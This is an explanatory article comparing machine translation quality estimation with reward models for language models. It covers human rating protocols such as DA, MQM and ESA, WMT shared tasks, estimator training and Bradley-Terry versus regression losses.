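# What machine translation quality estimation teaches about building reward models

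## What quality estimators and reward models are

Quality estimation (QE) means predicting how good a machine translation is from the source text and the translation alone, with no correct translation to check against. Translation researchers have worked on it since the early 2000s, at first to warn users about bad output. A reward model similarly scores a large language model's answer to a request, and training then pushes the language model towards answers with higher scores. Today's translation estimators draw on two decades of human ratings, public competitions and published failures. People who build reward models face many of the same problems but mostly publish elsewhere, which raises the question of how much of this work they could reuse.

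### One sentence, two translations

WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs a yearly evaluation campaign for the field. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), the report on one of its tasks, uses the Italian sentence *Non parliamo italiano* as an example. One possible translation is "We don't speak Italian." Another is "I don't speak Spanish!", which the report gives an illustrative score of 25%. The Italian sentence is one *segment*, the unit of text that a system translates and an evaluator scores. Segments range from a single sentence to a few paragraphs.

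A *metric* is any automatic procedure that gives a translation a quality score. Traditional metrics need a *reference*, meaning a human translation of the same source. Suppose the human translator wrote "We do not speak Italian." BLEU, for years the standard metric, counts the words and runs of words that an output shares with the reference, and penalizes outputs that are too short. The good candidate shares three words with this reference and the bad one shares only "speak", so BLEU ranks the good one higher, but the good one still loses credit for a harmless contraction. A QE model has no reference, only the Italian source and the English candidate, so it needs some representation of meaning that spans both languages.

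A QE model is a function r(x, y) that takes a source x and an output y and returns a number. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this notation for a QE model that serves as a reward model. The same definition applies to a general assistant, with x as the user's request and y as the answer. An LLM judge computes the same kind of function, but the score comes from the text a general language model writes when prompted with x, y and scoring instructions. (Many judges compare two answers instead of scoring one.) The 2025 WMT task included both kinds of model, and neither of these two examples uses a reference translation: COMETKiwi, a network fine-tuned on human ratings, and GEMBA-V2, a way of prompting GPT-4.1 mini.

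The numbers do not always mean the same thing, though. QE models usually learn from ratings on a fixed scale, which people produce by scoring a whole translation from 0 to 100 (direct assessment, DA), by marking each error with a category and severity (Multidimensional Quality Metrics, MQM), or by marking error spans and then giving a score (Error Span Annotation, ESA). Reward models commonly learn from comparisons, through the Bradley-Terry model:

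P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂))

This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to one request leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Comparisons between answers to the same request can therefore teach a model to rank those answers, but they don't ensure that a score of 3 means the same thing for different requests.

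### What people do with the score

A constant offset in the scores for a particular source sentence matters more for some uses than for others. To compare two translation systems, a developer runs both on the same test set and averages each system's scores, so the offset cancels out. But a translation company that publishes every segment scoring above a threshold, and sends the rest to a human editor, needs a score that means the same thing on every segment. WMT (2026) added a subtask for this case, in which participants label each segment as error-free or not. Developers also use a threshold to filter training data, scoring every sentence pair collected from the web and discarding those that fall below it.

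In best-of-n selection, a system samples n outputs for one input and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the ranking of outputs for that input matters. Quirk (2004), in *Training a Sentence-Level Machine Translation Confidence Measure*, tried an early, related method with two systems. Quirk kept Microsoft's translation if its confidence score cleared a cutoff, and otherwise used the translation from a rival system, Systran. On 100 test sentences that humans scored from 1 to 4, Microsoft's system alone averaged 2.51 and the selected mixture averaged 2.55. Picking the better translation every time would have given 2.65. The gain was small, but the estimator had no information about Systran's output.

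The remaining use is as a training signal. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, distinguishes feedback models used at decoding time, as in best-of-n, from those used during training. The model being trained is called the *policy*, a probability distribution over outputs y given an input x. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) typically starts from a policy that developers have already fine-tuned on good examples. People rate or compare its outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and an algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to raise the average of r(x, y) over the policy's own outputs. In a simple version, He and colleagues sampled eight translations of each source sentence, fine-tuned the policy on the one that the QE model scored highest, and repeated the cycle for ten or twenty rounds.

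Training requires a more reliable score than the other uses do, because the policy changes in response to the score. If r overrates some kind of bad output, a comparison between systems becomes slightly noisier, but a policy trained on r may produce more and more of that output. This problem is called overoptimization.

### From confidence estimation to a yearly task

Quality estimation was first called confidence estimation. In *Confidence estimation for machine translation*, Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2004) studied how to determine whether Chinese-to-English output was correct, for whole sentences and for single words. They first proposed several definitions of "correct", since the word has no obvious meaning for a translation.

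Researchers also disagreed about where training labels should come from. Human judgments were expensive, so a 2003 workshop at Johns Hopkins University had trained its estimators on a very large number of automatic scores. Quirk compared the two kinds of label. Six people rated each of 500 Spanish-to-English translations of technical text, and Quirk used 350 of them for training. The other training set had 15,000 translations, labelled automatically by their word-level distance from a reference. Quirk then measured how well each estimator separated good test sentences from bad ones, on a scale where chance gives 0.5 and perfection 1. A linear regression reached 0.83 with the 350 human-labelled sentences and at best 0.78 with the 15,000. The comparison covered only one translation system and one set of features, with few test sentences, but it is an early example of the choice reward-model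 builders face between human labels and cheaper automatic ones.

WMT began in 2006 as a workshop on statistical machine translation. Each year its organizers collect translations of a fresh test set from many systems, recruit people to judge them, and release the data. They treat the human judgments as primary and use them to test the automatic metrics. *Findings of the 2012 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2012) reports the first QE task, which drew submissions from 11 teams. The task covered only one system's English-to-Spanish translations of news text. According to the task description, WMT's *Shared Task* (2012), three professional translators scored each translation from 1 to 5 by how much editing it needed, and participants had to predict the average. The label therefore measured editing effort, which could differ from a reader's idea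 of quality.

Metrics and QE were separate tasks until WMT merged them in 2025. Lavie and colleagues describe a single contest over 16 language pairs, in which reference-based metrics, reference-free estimators and LLM judges all predict the same human scores. Participants got no references for two of the pairs, English to Italian and English to Maasai. The 2026 edition kept the merged format and optional references, but changed where the references come from. Professional translators wrote the 2025 references from scratch, while for 2026 the organizers planned to obtain them by correcting machine output or by generating and selecting them automatically.

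### Translation systems that learned from ratings

For most of this history, nobody trained a translation system on QE scores. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) wrote that this was possible in principle, but that the main purpose of QE had been to predict editing effort. Their work belonged to a line of research, centred on Heidelberg University, that started from the problem of training translation systems on feedback rather than from QE.

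That research started with simulated users. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) had a system propose one translation and gave it one number in return, computed with BLEU against a hidden reference. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017) extends the method to neural translation and explains that the term "bandit" comes from slot machines. A gambler learns what the chosen machine paid, but not what the others would have paid. *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2016) also tried simulated preferences between two translations, and found that these led to the fastest learning among the objectives it compared. Amazon and Heidelberg then turned the idea into a WMT competition, described in *A Shared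 Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017). Systems translated about 1.3 million product-description segments one at a time and received a single score for each.

Human ratings are noisier than BLEU scores. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) tested how much this noise matters when training a translation model, which they already called a policy. They rounded the simulated scores into a few bins, skewed them to imitate non-experts, and added random scatter. They fitted the amount of scatter to 7,200 sentences that several people had rated. At realistic noise levels, their system learned about as well as it did without noise.

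In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tried to improve machine translation with feedback from eBay users. They found the site's five-star ratings too unreliable to produce a significant improvement, but feedback inferred from a cross-lingual search task did help.

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler responded to that failure with a study that contains nearly every part of modern RLHF. Sixteen people rated 800 English translations of German TED talks on a scale from 1 to 5, and fourteen people compared the same translations in pairs. The researchers trained one reward estimator on the ratings by regression and another on the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. Neither estimator used a reference when it scored a translation. Reinforcement learning against the regression estimator raised the translation system from 27.0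 to 28.1 BLEU, and the pairwise estimator raised it to 27.8. Learning directly from the logged ratings, without an estimator, gave 27.5. With an estimator, training is not limited to the 800 rated translations, because the estimator can score as many new ones as training requires.

The experiment gained one BLEU point using 800 ratings, but the estimators also trained on 90,000 other translations with BLEU-based scores to prevent overfitting. The reported gains are in automatic metrics, not new human judgments. The regression estimator was also weak, with an absolute rank correlation of about 0.22 with a standard edit-distance measure on held-out translations. This poor reward model still gave a useful signal, but in a short and cautious training run that kept the samples close to what the system would have produced anyway.

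*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) drew on this experience to argue that language-model researchers of the time had promoted pairwise preferences for summarization and language modelling without evaluating how reliable those preferences were. He and colleagues closed the remaining gap in 2024 by using modern QE models as the reward.

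### Two literatures

RLHF first appeared in 2017 for games and robotics, and work on summarization in 2020 made it popular for text, according to *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025). Gehrmann argues that evaluation metrics and reward models are much the same. Both take generated text and return a judgment of its quality, both are meant to agree with people, and both pick up spurious cues from their training data. Yet the two research communities rarely read each other's work, so they invent separate terms for the same methods and repeat each other's mistakes.

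Gehrmann does not want to merge metrics and reward models. A measure becomes less trustworthy when it serves as a training target (Goodhart's law), so the two need separate uses even where they share methods. They also differ in scope. A translation metric scores one task under fairly stable definitions, while a reward model may have to judge whether an assistant rightly refused a request, which depends on the deploying company's policy.

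Gehrmann counted citations to show that the communities are separate. The study sampled up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025, giving roughly 10,000 citations per field per year. It assigned a cited paper to evaluation metrics if the title or abstract contained "metric", to LLM judges if it contained "judge", and to reward models if it contained "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy". Less than 10% of citations went from one field to another, while almost 40% stayed within the field for reward modelling and 15 to 20% did for metrics.

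The last figure is the right baseline for the 10%. Most references in a paper are to models, data sets and particular tasks, so even in metrics papers, less than a fifth of references are to recognizable metrics work. The gap between the fields looks real but smaller than "under 10%" suggests. Gehrmann chose keywords that avoid false matches but miss some true ones, and advises caution with the exact numbers. The search is especially likely to miss QE papers, which often use "estimation" or "confidence" where others write "metric". The title and abstract of He and colleagues' paper on QE as a reward model contain "reward" but not "metric", so a reward-model paper that cited it would have been counted as citing its own field. Broad keywords such as "policy", on the other hand, inflate the reward-model share. For LLM judges, the search found only 8, 25 and 43 papers in the last three years,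 too few to support any conclusion.

Gehrmann's citation count gave similar results with 100 or 200 papers per field. Reward-model papers also cited mainly machine-learning venues, while metrics papers cited a wider range. The count cannot measure influence that spreads without citations, through shared code or people who change jobs. It also cannot show that the separation between the fields has made any reward model worse. That requires testing metrics and reward models directly on each other's benchmarks, and Gehrmann ran two small tests of this kind.

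## How people rate translations

Learned metrics and reward models are both trained on human judgments, so they can reproduce faults in those judgments. Translation researchers have changed how they collect ratings several times over two decades, and they have measured the effects of some of these changes.

Our running example is the Italian sentence *La riunione di giovedì è stata rinviata perché il direttore è malato*, which means "Thursday's meeting has been postponed because the director is ill." Suppose a system produces "The meeting of Thursday was cancelled because the directer is ill." The serious error is "cancelled", since *rinviata* means "postponed". The translation also has an awkward phrase, "The meeting of Thursday", and a misspelling, "directer".

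### Direct assessment: one number

Under direct assessment (DA), a rater might give the sentence about the meeting 65 out of 100. The rater does not have to point to an error or explain the number.

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) traces how WMT arrived at this protocol. In 2006 and 2007, WMT's raters scored adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) and fluency separately. From 2008 they ranked competing translations of the same sentence, which took less effort and produced better agreement. WMT returned to scores after a 2013 experiment by Graham and colleagues. According to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), Graham's team compared five-point and 100-point scales for judging fluency and reported that raters were more consistent on the 100-point scale. WMT made DA its official measure in 2017 and added written descriptions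 of quality levels in 2022. WMT thus went back to ratings, while RLHF mostly settled on comparisons.

Some raters are stricter than others, and some use more of the scale. WMT therefore published a standardized score next to the raw one:

z = (s − m) / d

Here s is the score a rater gave to one translation, m is the average of all that rater's scores, and d is the standard deviation of those scores. Suppose one rater averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and gives the example translation 65. A stricter rater averages 60 with a standard deviation of 20, and gives it 30. Both scores become −1.5. The correction assumes the two raters saw translations of roughly equal quality. If the second rater received worse translations, standardizing hides a real difference in quality.

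WMT also discards the ratings of people who appear unreliable. In 2020 this left an average of only 0.47 ratings per segment for English to German and 0.86 for Chinese to English. A common way to catch careless raters is to damage a translation on purpose. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words and had each annotator rate both versions. One damaged sentence, about postponing a meeting, ended in "squirrels tense". A rater who scores the damaged version as highly as the original was probably not reading. But this check can't identify a conscientious rater who doesn't know enough Italian to notice that "cancelled" is wrong.

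### MQM: a list of errors

Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators list a translation's errors, and a formula converts them into a score. MQM began in two European research projects as a general framework with a large catalogue of possible errors, from which users can select the ones they need. Most translation researchers now use the version that Freitag and colleagues designed.

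The annotator reads a document in order, highlights each error in a segment, and gives it a category and a severity. The main categories are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and locale (the format of dates, names or currencies), each with subcategories. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader. A minor error is noticeable but does not change the meaning. Annotators can also record a neutral remark, which costs nothing. For the example, the result might be:

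| Highlighted text | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cancelled" | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | −5 |
| "meeting of Thursday" | Style: awkward | Minor | −1 |
| "directer" | Fluency: spelling | Minor | −1 |
| Total | | | −7 |

Freitag and colleagues write the same total as a penalty of 7, so that 0 is a perfect score. Minor punctuation errors add only 0.1, because software can easily fix them. If a segment is too garbled for anyone to separate its errors, the annotator marks all of it as a "non-translation", for a penalty of 25. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, so 25 is also the worst possible score.

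Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for a major error empirically, although the MQM standard recommends 10. They tried weights from 1 to 10, repeatedly resampled their ratings, and checked how stable the ranking of systems was each time. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling systems apart. That is a good reason to use it for comparing systems, but the experiment didn't measure how much an error hurts a reader. If the formula is used as a reward, five spelling mistakes are penalized as much as one sentence that reverses the meaning of the source.

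### ESA: mark the errors, then score

Kocmi and colleagues designed Error Span Annotation (ESA) as a cheaper compromise. The annotator highlights each error and marks it as minor or major, but does not choose a category. They mark omissions with a special tag. Then, with the highlights still visible, they score the whole segment from 0 to 100. In the example, the annotator would highlight the same three spans and might then give a score of 50.

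No formula connects the 50 to the spans. Applying the MQM weights to the spans would give −7, but the designers had two objections to scoring this way. First, the sum grows with the length of the text. If the source and its translation each appeared twice in the segment, the score would drop to −14 with no change in quality. Second, the sum can count one mistake twice. In one of their German examples, the translator picked the wrong verb for "enter", which also made the auxiliary verb wrong. The annotator marked two spans for this one mistake and gave the segment an overall score of 70.

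### Professionals and crowd workers

For years WMT relied on researchers and crowd workers to rate translations, because professional translators cost more. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting the use of crowd workers had tested older translation systems. Anyone fluent in the language can tell when a translation is bad, but the errors that remain in good translations are harder to spot. Whether crowd workers could spot them became an urgent question after Hassan and colleagues, relying partly on ratings from bilingual crowd workers, claimed in 2018 that their system matched professional translators on Chinese news.

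Freitag and colleagues tested how much the raters and the protocol matter by rating the WMT 2020 translations again. They covered 1,418 segments from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English, with ten translations of each. Three of the ten German translations and two of the ten English ones were by humans. The researchers then compared four sets of ratings:

- WMT's own scores from 0 to 100. Researchers and translators had rated the German output. Crowd workers had rated the English output, by comparing it with a human translation instead of the Chinese source.
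- Crowd workers' scores from 0 to 6, with one rating per segment.
- Professional translators' scores on the same 0 to 6 scale, with three ratings per segment.
- MQM annotations by a separate group of professionals, also with three per segment.

The table gives the rank of six of the ten German translations under each set of ratings. Human P is a paraphrase that linguists made by rewriting an existing human translation with as many different words and structures as they could.

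| Translation | WMT 2020 | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.02 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2.25 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2.33 |

Professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation under every protocol they used. The gap was large under MQM, where the best machine system's penalty was more than twice that of the two ordinary human translations. WMT's raters had ranked the paraphrase last. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easy to check against the source, but WMT's raters for this language pair were not crowd workers. Crowd workers using the 0 to 6 scale ranked the paraphrase fifth.

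The disagreement was worse for Chinese to English. WMT's crowd workers scored only one of the two human translations and ranked it last of nine, while professionals ranked the human translations first and second. Overall, the WMT ranking correlated negatively with the MQM ranking.

This study, often cited as evidence for MQM, is at least as much evidence for using professional raters. When crowd workers and professionals used the same 0 to 6 scale, only the professionals consistently ranked the human translations highest. Some of that advantage may come from averaging, because the professionals supplied three ratings per segment and the crowd supplied one. Professionals using MQM ranked the systems in nearly the same order as professionals using the 0 to 6 scale. MQM made more difference to individual segments, where the two professional groups agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of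 about 0.5, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation).

MQM also shows what the systems got wrong. From English to German, machine translations lost over four times as many points to mistranslation as human ones. Human translators lost more points than the systems for adding material not in the source. Counting only major errors gave nearly the same ranking as counting all errors.

The choice of ratings also changed how accurate automatic metrics appeared. Freitag and colleagues compared the metrics from WMT's 2020 competition with both sets of human scores. For English to German, the average correlation at the level of whole systems was 0.54 with WMT's ratings and 0.88 with MQM. For Chinese to English, it was 0.32 with WMT's ratings and 0.55 with MQM. Nearly all the metrics agreed with the professionals better than WMT's raters did, so a developer testing a metric against the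 WMT ratings would have attributed the raters' mistakes to the metric.

These figures cover only machine translations. When the researchers added the human translations to the German comparison, the average rank correlation between the metrics and MQM fell from 0.64 to 0.12. The metrics could rank the machine systems but did not score the better human translations above them. A reward model with the same weakness would give a policy little reward for improving on the kind of output current systems produce.

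### Agreement and cost

MQM is expensive. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that its trained annotators can cost twice as much per hour as the translators or bilingual speakers who do DA, and that an MQM segment can cost up to about ten times as much as a DA segment. Freitag and colleagues calculated that ranking systems with a rank correlation of 0.9 to their full results took 951 segment ratings per system from English to German and 3,720 from Chinese to English. With a fixed budget, the ranking was more stable when they spread the ratings over many documents, took three consecutive sentences from each, and had annotators rate the same sentences for every system.

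Kocmi and colleagues tested whether ESA could reduce the effort of annotation. They took English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one human from WMT 2023 and had separate groups annotate 207 segments of each. Eight bilingual annotators and ten translators used ESA, and ten experienced annotators used MQM. The typical annotator took 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. The researchers treated the MQM annotations that WMT had already collected as the ground truth. ESA and the new MQM run each put 94.9% of the system pairs in the same order as those annotations, and DA did clearly worse. In this test of one language pair, ESA therefore matched MQM for ranking systems while taking less time and not requiring MQM specialists.

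Individual judgments were much less consistent. WMT's annotators had marked 3.37 errors per segment, while the new MQM group marked 0.53 in the same translations. When the MQM annotators repeated their work two months later, they marked an overlapping error in only about 30% of cases, and the same error with the same severity and subcategory in 8%. In the ESA groups, the translators marked more errors than the bilingual annotators (1.00 per segment against 0.45) but still gave slightly higher overall scores (84.5 against 81.8). Raw error counts evidently depend on how thorough the annotator is. The overall scores also ranked systems better than scores calculated by formula from the errors the same annotators marked.

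The ESA paper reports better agreement for ESA than for MQM, both between annotators and when the same annotator rated a text twice. The correlation between annotators' scores was 0.48 for ESA and 0.28 for MQM. But the ESA figure compares two groups who used the same interface, while the MQM figure compares the new group with WMT's, who had used a different interface and seen the translations in a different order. When the same annotator rated a text twice, ESA had the higher linear correlation (0.40 against 0.19), but MQM had the higher rank correlation (0.21 against 0.15). The evidence that ESA is cheaper is stronger than the evidence that it is more consistent. Under either protocol, disagreement between annotators limits how closely any metric can appear to match them.

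ESA annotators scored the intact version of a translation above the deliberately damaged one in 86% of cases, and MQM annotators did so in 78%. But MQM annotators highlighted the random words in the damaged version 76% of the time, and ESA annotators only 56%. An ESA annotator can lower the score without marking the error, which is fine for ranking systems but leaves gaps in the data for training a model to locate errors.

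### Several translations at once

WMT used ESA in 2024, and in 2025 for all but two of the language pairs in its general translation task. ESA's main remaining weakness was that annotators saw each translation alone. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) puts several translations of the same document side by side. The annotator marks errors in each and scores each from 0 to 100. Written descriptions explain the score ranges. For example, 65 to 80 means the translation needs only light proofreading.

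The researchers tested this on English-to-Japanese translations of 97 segments from WMT 2025. Each segment had nine machine translations and one by a professional. Professional translators saw one, two, three or four versions per screen. The researchers also included two duplicate translations to see whether annotators would score the same text the same way twice. Duplicates measure the ordinary noise in a careful rater's scores, which a string of random words does not.

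With three translations on the screen instead of one, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 seconds to 53.7, mostly because annotators no longer had to reread the source for each translation. Two annotators who scored the same translation differed by 17 points on average, down from 20. Each annotator's own scores for duplicates were no more consistent, differing by 10.5 points with three translations and 9.7 with one. Annotators also marked fewer errors per segment (1.5, down from 1.9), so part of the time saved may come from less thorough marking.

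When raters see translations together, a good one may make its neighbours look worse. Zouhar and colleagues found such an effect, but it was small, usually less than one point out of 100. Since they chose the neighbours at random, the effect should largely cancel out in a system's average. A translation's position on the screen made very little difference to its score.

The human translation's rank changed with the new layout. It came fifth of ten when annotators saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a translation model called Algharb. The top scores were close, so the change may be noise. But professionals no longer put human translations first by a wide margin, as they did when comparing them with the 2020 systems. In WMT's 2023 evaluation, the human translation had come first for only 2 of 8 language pairs, but Kocmi and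 colleagues treat that result as evidence against DA, which WMT used that year.

WMT (2026) planned to use contrastive evaluation throughout its general translation task. It chose *Pearmut*, an annotation tool that Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) built to make human evaluation easier to set up. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page gives the resulting paper the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", which indicates that the organizers went ahead. The competition for automatic metrics uses the same contrastive scores as its target.

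"Dynamic" refers to the WMT organizers' plan to save more money by rating weaker systems less and less as the evaluation went on. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) analyses methods of this kind. In one, annotators first rate a few outputs from every system. After that, a system's chance of being chosen for the next rating is proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. With four systems, the leader would get 48% of the new ratings and the others 24%, 16% and 12%. In simulations on WMT data, this method ranked the top systems more accurately than an equal split of the same budget.

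With unequal sampling, a system that annotators rate on only a few segments may happen to get hard ones. To correct for this, the paper assumes that each score is the sum of the system's quality, the segment's difficulty and random noise, and then estimates the missing scores. Because of the sampling, the ratings will also contain fewer examples of bad translations, so a developer who trains a QE model on them may need to find such examples elsewhere.

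Researchers have also tried to save annotators' time by having a QE model highlight likely errors and a person correct the highlights. An estimator trained on the corrected annotations then learns partly from labels that leave out errors both the earlier model and the annotator missed.

### Ratings or comparisons for a reward model

The studies above all judge a protocol by how well it ranks systems. In a 2018 study of TED talk translations, Kreutzer and colleagues instead asked whether five-point ratings or comparisons are better for training a reward estimator. Their raters were university students fluent in German and English. The 800 translations formed 400 pairs, similar in length but different in quality, and students who compared them could also state no preference. Some items appeared twice.

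The students found comparing two translations slightly easier than scoring one, but they did not agree with each other more when comparing. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the five-point ratings reached 0.23 and the comparisons 0.24. Standardizing each student's ratings, as WMT does for DA, raised agreement on the ratings to 0.28. Comparisons can't be standardized this way because they have no scale. Students who compared pairs were more consistent with themselves (0.51 against 0.40), but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant.

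The estimators trained on these judgments differed more. On the edit-distance test, the estimator trained on ratings reached 0.22, while the one trained on comparisons reached only 0.13. Ratings also led to the larger gain in BLEU, so Kreutzer and colleagues concluded that they were the more useful feedback.

That conclusion needs qualification. The researchers also trained both estimators on artificial judgments computed from BLEU, which contained no human noise. The estimator that learned from artificial comparisons still reached only 0.13, so unreliable students can't explain its weakness. The test may be partly responsible, because it ranks translations of many different sentences in one list, while the comparisons were all between translations of the same sentence. Comparisons might have done better on a test of best-of-n selection.

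The study also casts doubt on rater agreement as a goal in itself. When the researchers kept only the eight raters who were most consistent with themselves, agreement on the five-point scale rose from 0.28 to 0.51. The estimator barely improved, from 0.22 to 0.23, and the translation system trained with it did not improve. Dropping half the raters also meant averaging over fewer people, which may have cancelled the benefit of higher agreement.

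The students' comments match problems that translation researchers later tried to solve. Students who gave scores struggled to weigh different kinds of error and to rate long sentences with one or two essential mistakes. MQM and ESA help by having annotators mark the errors before anyone computes or chooses a score. Students who compared pairs struggled when the two translations were similar or equally bad, and a tie did not record which was the case. Contrastive ESA would record this, because the annotator sees both translations together but scores each one separately. Such data would give a reward model both comparisons and an absolute scale.

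### What is known about language-model preferences

There is much less evidence on how raters and protocols affect preference data for language models. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* reported in 2020 that researchers had hardly studied how best to learn from real human feedback, and that the noise in it can be high enough to prevent learning altogether. Comparisons still became the norm, which Zouhar and colleagues attribute to a lack of protocols for absolute scores outside translation. On Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models, volunteers read two answers and pick one. Like WMT's early raters, they give a single verdict and do not have to identify any errors.

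If the translation results carry over to assistants, non-expert raters would undervalue good answers that are hard to check, as WMT's raters undervalued the paraphrase. A reward model trained on their ratings would learn to do the same, and the problem would grow as models improve and their remaining errors become harder to see. This is plausible, but translation data can't establish it. Professional translators are the obvious experts on translations, but an assistant's answers may need a doctor to judge them in one case and a programmer in the next, and many requests have no relevant expert.

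A direct test would have experts and non-experts judge the same answers, each using both comparisons and error marking, and then train a reward model on each of the four sets of judgments. The translation studies each cover part of this design. Freitag and colleagues varied the raters and the protocol but did not train a model on the results, while Kreutzer and colleagues trained models but used only students as raters.

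## How a reference-free estimator is trained

An estimator usually learns from translations that people have rated. Each training example has a source text, a translation and a human score, and training adjusts the model until its scores come close to the human ones. Designs differ mainly in how they represent the two texts and how they measure the difference between the model's scores and the human scores.

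### From hand-built features to language models

The first estimators used hand-picked features, such as the length of the source, the number of possible translations for each source word, and the probability of the output under a language model. A simple statistical model, like Quirk's linear regression, then gave each feature a weight. For example, a system translated the Italian sentence about the postponed meeting as "The meeting of Thursday was cancelled because the directer is ill." The misspelling "directer" would make the output less probable and lower its score. But the serious error, "cancelled", would hardly affect the score because it is a likely word in a sentence about a meeting.

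Pretrained encoders made it possible to compare meanings. An encoder is a neural network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers). After training on many languages, it tends to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) describes how the metric COMET encodes the source, the translation and a reference, then combines the results and uses a final layer, the regression head, to produce a score. COMET-QE does the same without the reference. COMETKiwi encodes the source and the translation together, so the network can compare individual words across the two languages.

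Google's MetricX is a larger language model fine-tuned for the same job. In *MetricX-24* (2024), Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues trained it in two stages, first on DA ratings alone and then on a mixture of MQM and DA ratings. They also added artificial examples of failures that are rare in the human data, such as a fluent translation of a different sentence.

GEMBA prompts a general language model such as GPT-4 and needs no training. The developer uses human ratings only to choose a prompt and check the results.

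### One translation from text to loss

The second training stage of MetricX-25 uses ratings to adjust an estimator built from Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. In one example, the input contains an Italian source, its English translation and a label for the type of score, "MQM". The network splits the text into tokens, computes vectors for them and reduces these to one number. The MQM annotation gave this translation a penalty of 7, so if the network predicts 4, the squared error is (4 − 7)² = 9. The training algorithm calculates how each parameter affected the error and shifts them all slightly, so that the next prediction for this input is closer to 7.

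The same translation also had a DA rating of 65 out of 100. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) explains that the second stage converts raw DA ratings to the MQM scale, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 25. A linear conversion gives (100 − 65) / 4 = 8.75. Without a label for the rating type, the network would receive identical text with two different targets, and the prediction with the lowest squared error would be their average, 7.875. With the label, it can learn that DA and MQM raters distribute their scores differently.

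### Squared error or Bradley-Terry

For a source x, a translation y and a human score h, regression minimizes

(r(x, y) − h)²

For pairs in which people preferred y₁ to y₂, the Bradley-Terry formula from the first section can also take the form

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and training minimizes −log P. If a correct translation of the meeting sentence scores 2 and the one with "cancelled" scores 1, the model gives the correct one a σ(1) = 73% chance of being preferred, for a loss of 0.31.

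As the first section explained, adding the same offset to every score for one source doesn't change the differences between those scores. Adding any function c(x) of the source x to the scores therefore leaves a loss based on these differences unchanged. Under squared-error regression, adding 5 to a perfect prediction raises the loss from 0 to 25.

Suppose c is 5 for the meeting sentence and −5 for another sentence whose flawless translation had scored 2. The translation with "cancelled" now gets 6 and the flawless one gets −3. A company that publishes everything above 0 would publish the wrong one. Best-of-n selection and comparisons of systems on one test set avoid this problem.

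Reinforcement learning falls in between. A basic policy-gradient algorithm changes the policy π in proportion to the reward times ∇ log π(y | x), the direction that makes output y more likely. The average contribution of the offset is

Σ π(y | x) c(x) ∇ log π(y | x) = c(x) ∇ Σ π(y | x) = c(x) ∇ 1 = 0

where the sums run over all outputs y. The offset therefore doesn't bias training, but with only a few samples per source it adds noise. Many algorithms remove it by subtracting the average reward of several outputs for the same input.

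Human scores don't guarantee comparability either, because the same score may mean different things in different languages. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on artificial translations of controlled quality and found that the metrics' scores were biased across languages. It proposes a correction that aligns the score distributions.

### A translation metric trained as a reward model

In *ReMedy*, Tan and Monz (2025) trained a translation metric with the Bradley-Terry objective. They argue against regression because its targets are noisy. Even on MQM data, the rank correlation between annotators is typically only 0.2 to 0.45. Standardizing each rater's scores helps metrics at the segment level but can make them worse at ranking systems.

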